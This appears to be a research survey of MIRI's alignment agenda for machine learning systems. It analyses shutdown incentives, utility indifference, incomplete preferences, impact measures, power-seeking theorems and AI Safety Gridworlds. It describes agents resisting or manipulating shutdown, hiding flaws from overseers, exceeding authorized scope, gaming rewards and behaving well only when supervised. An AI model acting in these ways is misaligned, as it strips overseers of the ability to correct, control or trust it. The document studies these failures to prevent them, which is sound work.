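Both expectations assume that the agent has taken action *a*. The agent expects the same total score whether or not the button is pressed, so it won't give up even a little of that score to change the chance of a press. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down properly, because the bonus is already fixed and only its shutdown behavior can still affect its score.

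### The agenda's three requirements

Taylor and colleagues wanted a way to combine two objectives so that the agent would have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch from one to the other. The agent should also have an incentive to preserve its ability to switch, and reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect whatever triggers the switch.

Compensation does well on simple versions of the first requirement but fails the second. Suppose the button needs maintenance that lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. If the agent maintains it, continuing to run is worth 9.9, and the bonus raises the value of shutdown to 9.9 as well. The agent lets the button decay instead, because both outcomes are then worth 10.

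The agent has no incentive to prevent a failed shutdown, however low a value the designers assign to it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site and could program the machines to stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the designers value a shutdown with the machines still running at −1,000. The bonus rises to 1,010 and brings the total back to 10, so the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines stop.

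The third requirement fails too, because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button on tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and compensation makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button on tails could make the coin land heads.

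This also violates the first requirement, because the agent now has a reason to get the shutdown button pressed after bad news and to prevent a press after good news. For example, if its programmers would shut it down on learning of a result it rates very highly, it has an incentive to change how they would react.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about getting the agent to maintain the button, because the agent is supposed to behave exactly like an ordinary maximizer until the button is pressed, and an ordinary maximizer would not give up 0.1 to maintain a button it didn't expect anyone to use. Another version of Armstrong's method avoids this problem but makes the agent act on false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

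It isn't clear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its shutdown button working. Without a limit, the agent may use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it can still shut down. "Shut down" is also hard to define for an agent in the middle of a construction project. Stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, and dismantling the half-finished building would require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

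Armstrong had raised a related worry about self-improvement. He expected that an agent rewriting its own goals would normally keep the adjustment that made it indifferent, but he didn't prove it. The agent could also make other changes that defeated the adjustment's purpose, such as placing more value on turning against people in situations the adjustment didn't cover.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes deliberately giving an agent the goal of being shut down, a motive that a bonus of 9 creates by accident. Such an agent will press its own off-button if it can reach it. Designers could keep the button out of reach while the agent was useful, and an agent that became capable enough to escape their control would turn itself off. The paper discusses Soares and colleagues' objection that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argues that the problem is not so serious.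 That may be true of an agent whose easiest route is to break out and press the button, but an agent that finds it easier to alarm its operators into shutting it down is more dangerous.

### Relying on uncertainty about the goal

Other researchers expected these incentives to disappear if the agent was uncertain about its own goal. Taylor and colleagues cite two proposals from 2016, one by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others and one by Nate Soares. An agent that believes only its operators know the right objective has a reason to let them correct it, because their attempt to stop it is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

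The agent's incentive to defer to its operators depends on how confident it is that it has understood the goal. Suppose it has a plan that is worth 10 if it has understood the goal and −10 if it hasn't, and waiting for the operators' decision reduces the value by 0.1. The operators will block the plan if it is bad and allow it otherwise. If the agent thinks the chance of a misunderstanding is 40%, acting immediately is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 5.9. But if it puts that chance at 0.5%, acting immediately is worth 9.9 and waiting 9.85, so it doesn't wait. In this example, the incentive to defer disappears once the agent puts the chance of a misunderstanding below 1%, even if that estimate is wrong.

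Taylor and colleagues illustrate this objection with an agent that becomes confidently wrong. If a small error in the learning process convinced it that people ultimately value only the sensation of pleasure, it could have a strong incentive to gather resources and put as many people as possible on opiates. Soares and colleagues add that the operators' protests might not help, because the agent would treat them as information about which drugs work best rather than as a reason to abandon its interpretation.

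Taylor and colleagues also suggest a system that "knows it is flawed" and, because it regards people as less flawed, shuts down when they try to stop it. This is hard to state formally. A straightforward approach is to list the ways the system might be flawed and have it optimize for a mixture of them, but the list itself may be wrong.

### The power-seeking theorems

Omohundro's argument is informal, and critics have replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests the argument mathematically. It defines an agent's power in a situation as its ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The measure of power is the reward the agent could obtain from that point by acting optimally, averaged over many reward functions.

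Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent has been switched off, it has one possible future, with an average reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two final outcomes, it takes the better one and gets 2/3 on average. With ten outcomes, it averages 10/11. Staying on gives the agent more power than shutdown because it keeps more outcomes available.

The theorems then compare goals by rearranging their rewards. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the player can die to a ghost, end up with a cherry or end up with an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and only two make death the best outcome. In either of those two, swapping death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's gives a goal that favors survival. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that maximize their long-run average reward.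 If shutdown is one final state among many, most rearrangements of any reward function make avoiding shutdown optimal.

These results assume an agent that acts optimally, can observe its whole environment, and faces a finite number of situations. Real agents meet none of these conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of optimality with a weaker one, that the decision procedure be retargetable. This means roughly that changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. Any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of the available outcomes is retargetable, while an agent that always takes the same action is not.

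Turner and Tadepalli use the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. An older learning algorithm never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores the whole level can pursue many more outcomes, most of which require leaving the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

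The extension also covers some quantilizers. Suppose a quantilizer starts by treating the three Pac-Man outcomes as equally likely and picks at random from the best two. In four of the six assignments, death is among the best two and the agent dies half the time. In the other two, it never dies. Averaged over all six, it dies a third of the time, as often as a maximizer or an agent that chooses completely at random. The result therefore comes mostly from the number of outcomes rather than the strength of optimization.

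The argument from symmetry doesn't apply directly to a quantilizer that imitates people, because swapping the rewards leaves its base distribution unchanged. If people in its position would almost never resist shutdown, the quantilizer's cap on how much it can raise any action's probability keeps resistance rare, whatever its reward function.

The theorems don't show that any particular AI system will seek power. They count every rearrangement of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards carefully and may avoid the bad ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but think rewards that avoid the problem may be hard to specify. The theorems also don't establish when an agent's gain in power comes at people's expense. An agent may have good reasons to stay on. Turner and Tadepalli mention a robotic mapmaker that people would want to prevent its own deactivation.

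Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that neither the theorems nor the informal defenses support a strong enough claim to sustain the argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions, including that an agent maximizes a sum of rewards over time. It gives a more general formal case that power is useful for most goals, but does not defend the further claim that this makes advanced AI catastrophically risky.

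Turner has argued that training with a reward shapes a system's behavior without necessarily making the system pursue the reward, so a theorem about optimal behavior may not describe what training produces. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published reports of agents that exceeded their authorized scope during a test and broke into another company's systems. The reports show that the problem arises in practice, but METR judged that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, which is not evidence that they would resist shutdown.

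### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

If designers know how an agent's actions affect its score, they can look for unwanted incentives before they build it. Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others set out a method for this in 2021, using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of arrows that connect an agent's decision, the things it affects and its score. For the shutdown example, the main chain is

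agent's action → button works → agent keeps running → score

A separate arrow goes directly from the action to the score, because disabling the button costs 1.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could score higher by choosing how its action affects that variable. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through the variable to the score, the agent has no such incentive, whatever the probabilities and values are. Here such a path runs through the button, so the agent may have an incentive to control it.

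A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. With a bonus of exactly 8, the two effects of pressing the button cancel out and the incentive disappears, although the arrows remain. The test can also miss incentives if the diagram is incomplete. If the designers forget that the agent can influence the person who presses the button, they will omit that arrow and miss the incentive to manipulate that person.

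Designers can use the diagram to look for ways to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its recommendations can change users' opinions, which affect what they click, so it may have an incentive to make users more predictable. If designers instead reward it for the clicks it would get if users kept their original opinions, changing those opinions no longer increases its reward.

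In 2022 Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned this idea into a general method. Designers mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning the agent should not use it as a means to an end. A path-specific objective then counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate part.

In the shutdown example, the designers would mark the button as delicate and calculate the score as if the button were in its default, working state. An agent that expects a press then gets 2 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it disables it, because disabling the button loses a point and earns no credit for staying on. This removes the incentive to disable the button, and the designers don't need to add a finely tuned bonus.

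But the objective ignores both good and bad effects that pass through the button, so the agent has no reason to maintain it. Repairing the button would lower the agent's score from 2 to 1.9. The agent might also damage the button by accident, since the score would not discourage this. Path-specific objectives are therefore safest for things that ordinary activity is unlikely to disturb. They also protect only what the designers mark, so an agent that could not gain from controlling its button might still gain from buying more computers.

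### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is an impact measure meant to limit power-seeking without a list of things to protect. It penalizes an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot whose faulty reward function may lead it to break expensive equipment. The designers can correct the reward later, but they can't undo the damage. Breaking the equipment makes many other goals harder to achieve, so the penalty can discourage it even if the designers never thought of the equipment.

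The agent has its main reward and a set of auxiliary goals. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal after taking the action and after doing nothing. In simplified form, it then maximizes

main reward − λ × average change in its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals

The penalty counts both increases and decreases in the ability, and λ sets its strength. This discourages the robot from breaking things, which reduces its options, and from gathering resources, which increases them.

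Disabling a shutdown button is an example of the second kind. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, it will be shut down and its average ability to achieve the auxiliary goals will be 1. Disabling the button raises this ability to 6, a change of 5, and raises the main score from 2 to 9, a gain of 7. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5, which is less than the gain, so the agent still disables the button. With λ = 2, the penalty is 10, so the agent leaves the button alone.

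The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner found that even randomly generated goals led to conservative but effective behavior on small grids. He later applied the method to larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and change by simple rules. The agents also avoided side effects there without losing performance on their assigned task.

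AUP covers more of Omohundro's list than compensation or path-specific objectives do, because money, computing power and survival all affect an agent's ability to pursue other goals. But it offsets these incentives with a penalty instead of removing them. If the main reward for gaining power is large enough, the agent will accept the penalty. The remaining incentive also gives the agent a reason to look for ways of gaining power that the auxiliary goals don't capture, like the agent that looks for deceptions outside a penalty's definition. Turner writes that he does not present a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

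### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing the incentive to avoid shutdown by giving the agent preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, if the agent will be shut down at noon, it may prefer making ten paperclips to making five, but it has no preference between making five before a noon shutdown and making 100 before an evening one.

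Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose the first if it improves even slightly, while an agent with no preference between them may still have none after the improvement. In the earlier example, compensation works only if shutting down is worth about as much to the agent as continuing to run, so a change in its prospects can restore the motive to interfere. With incomplete preferences, continuing to run could be worth 10, 11 or 50 and the agent would still have no reason to give anything up for it.

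Training such an agent requires an unusual reward. In 2024, Thornley and several co-authors tested one in small grid worlds, where an agent collected coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. The agent was rewarded for the coins it collected relative to the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so long runs had no built-in advantage. The reward shrank if the agent kept choosing the same length. Since the agent couldn't remember its earlier choices, the best strategy was to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

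The agents learned to collect coins effectively whether the run was short or long, and they varied how long they ran. Agents trained on an ordinary reward learned to collect the most coins, which usually meant delaying shutdown. These experiments show that training can produce the intended pattern in very simple agents, but not that a large model would have the same preferences in situations unlike its training.

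Random choice in a grid world also differs from the behavior designers want, since an agent that chooses at random whether to delay its shutdown will sometimes delay it. In 2025 Thornley connected random choice to the desired behavior by proving that preferences of this kind, together with other conditions, imply that the agent ignores the probability of each possible running time while still trying to do as well as it can for each one.

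For instance, suppose an agent could stop at noon or in the evening, and disabling the button would make the evening much more likely. For each stopping time, the agent compares its score with and without disabling the button. Disabling it lowers the score by 1 in both cases and brings no benefit that the agent counts, so the agent leaves the button alone. The argument depends on resistance always lowering the score. If it didn't, the agent would have no reason to disable the button or to avoid doing so.

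Maintaining the button also brings no benefit that the agent counts. Maintenance would lower the agent's utility by 0.1 whether the agent stopped at noon or in the evening, and would otherwise change only the probability of each, so the agent would let the button decay. This fails the agenda's second requirement in the same way that compensation does. People would have to maintain the button themselves or give the agent a separate reason to do so.

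The proposal also does little to reduce the incentive to gather resources. An agent choosing between two runs that both end in the evening will normally prefer the one in which it has more money or computing power, if these help it make more paperclips. It would have no reason to resist a shutdown at noon, but it could do considerable damage before then.

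## Combining the hedges and testing whether they hold

An agent that accepts shutdown can still do damage before anyone shuts it down, so its designers would also want to limit how hard it pursues its goal. No single hedge prevents all damage, and some work properly only if another is in place.

### How the hedges depend on one another

Mild optimization can protect a flawed impact measure. An agent told to paint a car with minimal side impact may try as hard as it can to reduce the measured impact to zero. According to Arbital, searching through strange plans for tiny reductions tends to break any measure with even a subtle flaw. Taylor and colleagues imagine an impact-penalized agent that uses every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it.

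An example with invented numbers shows how much mild optimization could help. Suppose one plan in 100,000 does great damage but gets an impact score of zero because of a flaw in the measure, while every harmless plan scores above zero. An agent that draws a million plans at random and takes the one with the lowest score will almost certainly take a damaging one. If one plan in 20 has an acceptably low score, an agent that draws plans at random and takes the first acceptable one has a one-in-5,000 chance of taking a damaging one.

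Taylor and colleagues at MIRI expected large impacts to come more often from large efforts than from small ones. With a good definition of effort, designers could set an absolute limit on it, or have the system use only as much as it needs to be reasonably likely to succeed. They did not yet know how to measure optimization effort.

A cruder way to limit effort is to limit capability. Taylor and colleagues remark that many AI systems are mild optimizers only because they lack the resources to optimize harder. Game designers deliberately restrict how far ahead a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. The chess program can't rent more computers to search further, but a more capable system might. Tuning a system to be just good enough is therefore reliable only if designers also remove its incentive to acquire resources.

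An impact penalty can also give the agent new incentives, such as to hide from bystanders. An agent with a strong reason to keep running may try hard to do so, which puts more strain on both the penalty and the limit on optimization.

Experiments with language models offer some support for combining hedges. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles eliminated over-optimization only when combined with a small KL penalty.

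### The car-painting example

Yudkowsky uses a car-painting example on Arbital to argue for using several safeguards at once. The user wants one pink car, and each safeguard fails in its own way when used alone.

| Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| A limited goal, such as one pink car | The agent goes to tremendous lengths to make success slightly more certain |
| An impact penalty | The agent takes strange measures to reduce its side effects to nothing |
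| Mild optimization | The agent finds an easy plan that happens to turn galaxies into pink cars |

An agent with all three seems much more likely to paint the car and stop. Of these, only mild optimization is one of the agenda's four hedges, but a conservative planner could add further protection because no approved way of painting a car involves other galaxies.

Yudkowsky recommends making each part of the combination as safe as possible, then assuming that it still has a flaw and designing the other parts to cope. Designers should fix a known flaw even if another part may compensate for it.

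### When one flaw defeats several hedges

The benefit of combining hedges depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose a system has four hedges with equal failure rates, and harm occurs only if all four fail together.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all four fail, if each fails 10% of the time | If each fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.0006% |
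| One flaw defeats all four in 1% of cases, and other failures are independent | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| One flaw causes every failure | 10% | 5% |

If the hedges fail independently, they all fail together in only one case in 10,000. If a shared flaw defeats all of them in just 1% of cases, joint failure becomes about 100 times as likely, and halving each hedge's own failure rate hardly helps. Adding a fifth hedge with the same flaw would not help either. Eisenstein and colleagues found a small example of a shared flaw when all their reward models gave high scores to the same unwanted lists and vague summaries.

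The main reason to expect the hedges to fail together is that capable systems are good at search. Taylor and colleagues note that smarter systems are better at finding loopholes in training procedures and tests, so making a system more capable can make it less likely to do what people wanted. According to Arbital, the same kind of search can find loopholes in conservative concepts.

The hedges offer little protection against an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan, even if their flaws are independent. Suppose only one plan in 10,000 is harmful and gets past every constraint by chance, but those plans earn the highest scores. An agent that picked a plan at random would rarely choose one of them, but an agent that compares 100,000 plans will find about ten and choose one. If mild optimization fails, the other hedges therefore become much less reliable too.

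Building a second, unrestrained optimizer is a plan that might get past all four hedges:

- **Ambiguity detection:** if every rule the agent considers judges only whether the car ends up pink, the rules all accept the plan and the agent has nothing to ask.
- **Conservative concepts:** the finished car may be quite ordinary, and the plan may resemble approved ones if people already build AI systems for such work.
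- **Mild optimization:** the first agent may need little effort to build the second.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** the first agent may have no wish to gather resources or avoid shutdown, but this does not ensure that the second has none.

Designers could try to close the loophole by counting the second system's optimization against the first agent's limit. Arbital suggests that a mild agent might be allowed to build only systems that are equally mild. The limit should also cover optimizers that arise unintentionally inside the agent or in its surroundings. Arbital considered these failures hard to produce in the machine learning systems of the time or to represent faithfully in a toy problem, so it expected most progress to come from theory.

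### Holding until people can correct the error

A hedge may only need to keep the damage small until someone notices the wrong goal and corrects it. Taylor and colleagues hoped that conservative concepts, impact measures and mild optimization would produce systems that "fail gracefully" and that people could test and modify while using them.

The argument depends on how soon that happens. If a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, the total risk is about 10% over ten tasks and 63% over 100. The operators therefore have to find the flaw early, from mistakes that are small enough to survive. But a system with a flawed objective may have an incentive to hide the flaw, so this reply relies heavily on removing instrumental incentives. If a shared flaw defeats that hedge along with the others, it also delays correction.

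Limiting the system's uses and capabilities would help, because the hedges would then have to hold across fewer tasks and against a weaker search. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) set out a plan in which developers build an advanced system with the bare minimum of capabilities needed to automate a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks, enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI. Rob Bensinger added to the post that minimal capability should accompany intensive work on safety, not replace it.

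### Games with hidden glitches

Testing a hedge requires a situation where the stated objective and the intended result differ, and a measure of the intended result that the system never sees. Taylor and colleagues proposed building a series of games, similar to classic Atari games, with glitches that an agent could exploit through a clever sequence of moves. Researchers could then look for methods that score well without using the glitches and seem likely to generalize.

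Such a test would need controls. An ordinary maximizer has to find the glitch, because a weak agent would miss it even without a hedge. The hedged agent also has to play well, since an agent that does nothing avoids every glitch. Some glitches should be new to the hedge's designers, who might otherwise build a hedge that works only on the ones they know.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built something close to this. They cited MIRI's agenda among earlier efforts to turn worries about AI into technical problems. In their tests, an agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent sees a reward, but the researchers judge the agent by a hidden performance score. The two differ in four of the eight problems. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment.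 The table covers those four problems, one of which has two environments.

| Environment | Unwanted behavior that the reward allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Pressing a button that stops people from interrupting the agent | A2C pressed it; Rainbow did not |
| Side effects | Pushing a box where the agent cannot move it back | Both ignored whether they could move it back |
| Absent supervisor | Taking a shortcut that costs 30 points only when a supervisor is present | Both took it when the supervisor was absent |
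| Boat race | Going back and forth over one tile instead of around the track | Both did this |
| Tomato watering | Wearing a bucket that makes every plant look watered | Both did this |

Rainbow did well on the off-switch partly because, when an interruption overrode its move, it learned from the move that actually took place rather than the one it had selected. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation slightly to make it do this.

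In the other four problems, the reward matched what the researchers wanted but was hard to earn. One tested how agents handle conditions that change after training. The agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, which the researchers then moved by one cell. Reaching the goal was worth 50 points, minus one for each step, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5 on the new maps. Some agents ran straight into the lava and others kept bumping into a wall. They couldn't ask for help, so the test shows the need for ambiguity detection but doesn't measure how well any detection method works.

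Neither algorithm had a built-in safeguard, and Leike and colleagues expected both to fail when the reward was wrong. The results therefore show that the environments can reveal failures in an unhedged agent, but they don't show that hedges fail.

One objection is that the tests are unfair. In the boat race, going back and forth earns as much reward as completing laps, so the agent has no reason to prefer laps. Leike and colleagues reply that real rewards will have such gaps, and that agents should do what a reward was meant to encourage, not just what it literally specifies. They suggest giving agents general rules, such as preferring reversible actions, or giving them human advice, provided that nobody gives feedback on the test itself. They also argue that wrong rewards may deserve priority over the other problems, because an agent that handles change badly loses reward and so has a reason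 to improve, while an agent with a faulty reward has no reason to correct the fault.

Leike and colleagues caution that tests can reveal problems but cannot prove that there are none. In the absent supervisor problem, for example, a capable agent could behave well during testing and differently afterward, much as some diesel cars lowered their emissions only when they detected a test.

Testing hedges one at a time doesn't show how often they fail together. Each of the four hypothetical hedges would have a 10% failure rate in such tests, whether all four fail together once in 10,000 cases or once in ten. To be 95% confident that the joint rate is below one in 10,000, designers would need about 30,000 trials of the whole system without a joint failure, with search as powerful as the system will use in practice.

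Tests from 2025 and 2026 often use language models instead of small game-playing agents. Farquhar and colleagues' programming task resembles the game that Taylor and colleagues proposed. Trivial tests serve as the glitch, and separate, better tests serve as the hidden score. Huang and colleagues' AM-Bench measures how agents handle incomplete instructions. Researchers also still use simple grids, including the one where an agent can block a camera with a box. But each of these tests concentrates on one kind of safeguard, so they give little evidence of whether several would fail together.

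### The end of the research program at MIRI

Work on the agenda at MIRI lasted about a year. In May 2016 MIRI expected half of its research team to spend most of their time on it for at least the next year. Taylor, who officially led the work, had stopped by 2017 and explained why in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS is the agenda's abbreviation). She said she was not speaking for MIRI or anyone else involved.

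Taylor reported slow progress. She and others had thought about many of the eight problems and understood them slightly better, but only vaguely, and this had not led to concrete solutions. She gave specific reasons for only two problems:

- **Ambiguity identification:** she had developed some concrete ideas with a colleague's help, but in retrospect they looked like a dead end. She was not highly confident of this.
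- **Environmental goals:** it was unclear whether anyone could state the problem mathematically. She also thought it was philosophically hard, meaning that people's present ideas about it were too confused to formalize.

Her other reasons apply to the whole agenda, and she thought the main one was that the problems were very difficult. She had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, without a strong sense that solutions existed. Typically, the existing method was flawed and she had a vague intuition that something better was possible, perhaps because people can do it. Researchers on MIRI's older agenda had strongly expected their problems to have solutions, and had made more progress.

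The agenda was also very ambitious, since it tried to solve the whole alignment problem, including how to specify goals, assuming that powerful learning methods were already available. Taylor preferred theory to experiments, but the problems did not suit purely theoretical work because there was no clear mathematical standard for a good solution.

Taylor repeatedly found other work more promising, and while she was officially leading the agenda, she mostly worked on other subjects, including a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. She thought this was mostly the right decision, although it made the official account of the program "somewhat misleading". She had also come to doubt that following any fixed agenda was the best way to work, and to put less weight on making research easy for outsiders to understand.

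Her statement is therefore weak evidence that the hedges cannot work. It shows that a small group, whose leader was often busy elsewhere, did not find a good way to make progress in about a year. "Dead end" referred to her own line of thinking about ambiguity, not to the whole problem. Cohen and Hutter, and later Plaut and colleagues, proved new results about when an agent should ask for help, although their methods are far from practical. Taylor continued to recommend the agenda to newcomers as a useful list of problems and a valuable way of thinking about alignment.

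MIRI's own assessment was also low. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its executive director, Nate Soares, compared progress with earlier predictions on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI counted most work on the agenda as either error tolerance or value specification.

| Research area | 2015: predicted, actual | 2016: predicted, actual | 2017: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
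| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Logical uncertainty and related work | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2 |

Error tolerance already had disappointing scores in 2015, before the agenda began. The low predictions for 2017 reflected both the difficulty of the work and how many hours MIRI planned to spend on it. Soares also counted only results that MIRI expected to make public, and MIRI was moving effort into exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017.

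This change came as one argument for the agenda grew stronger. MIRI's researchers had come to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner and was therefore more likely to resemble existing machine learning, which was the case the agenda had set out to study. But the agenda's research problems still seemed hard to make progress on.

Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left MIRI by the time of its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which linked a shift in research priorities to their departure and the arrival of four new researchers. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the agenda among the topics of that year's research workshops. By December 2017 MIRI had placed most of the agenda under "robust delegation", a part of its older program about trusting another agent, such as an AI system, with a task. Much later, a commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024)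 welcomed the organization's turn toward policy and public outreach.

### Whether the agenda assumed that present methods could suffice

The agenda's focus on machine learning left its assumptions open to interpretation. MIRI may have been allowing for the possibility that existing methods, with some improvements, could both produce advanced AI and make it safe. Or it may have thought that existing methods might produce advanced AI, but that making it safe would require new ideas.

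MIRI's launch announcement supports the second reading. In it, MIRI asked what would happen if techniques similar to those of the time succeeded in creating artificial general intelligence, but did not claim that the same techniques could control it. In a discussion of the 2016 fundraising post *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a commenter from MIRI described the agenda's scenario as relatively pessimistic, because there might be little time before advanced AI arrived and the technology might be hardly more principled than deep learning. The post describes MIRI as fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced systems without new and more principled approaches.

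The first reading still has some basis. The same commenter was "somewhat optimistic" that good outcomes were possible even in this scenario. Taylor and colleagues suggested starting work on conservative concepts from existing techniques for dimensionality reduction and anomaly detection. But they described their list as mostly a survey of new research directions, and they wanted guarantees that existing techniques did not provide. By the time Taylor stopped this work, she thought researchers would have to change their basic concepts substantially before they could even choose the right problems to formalize.
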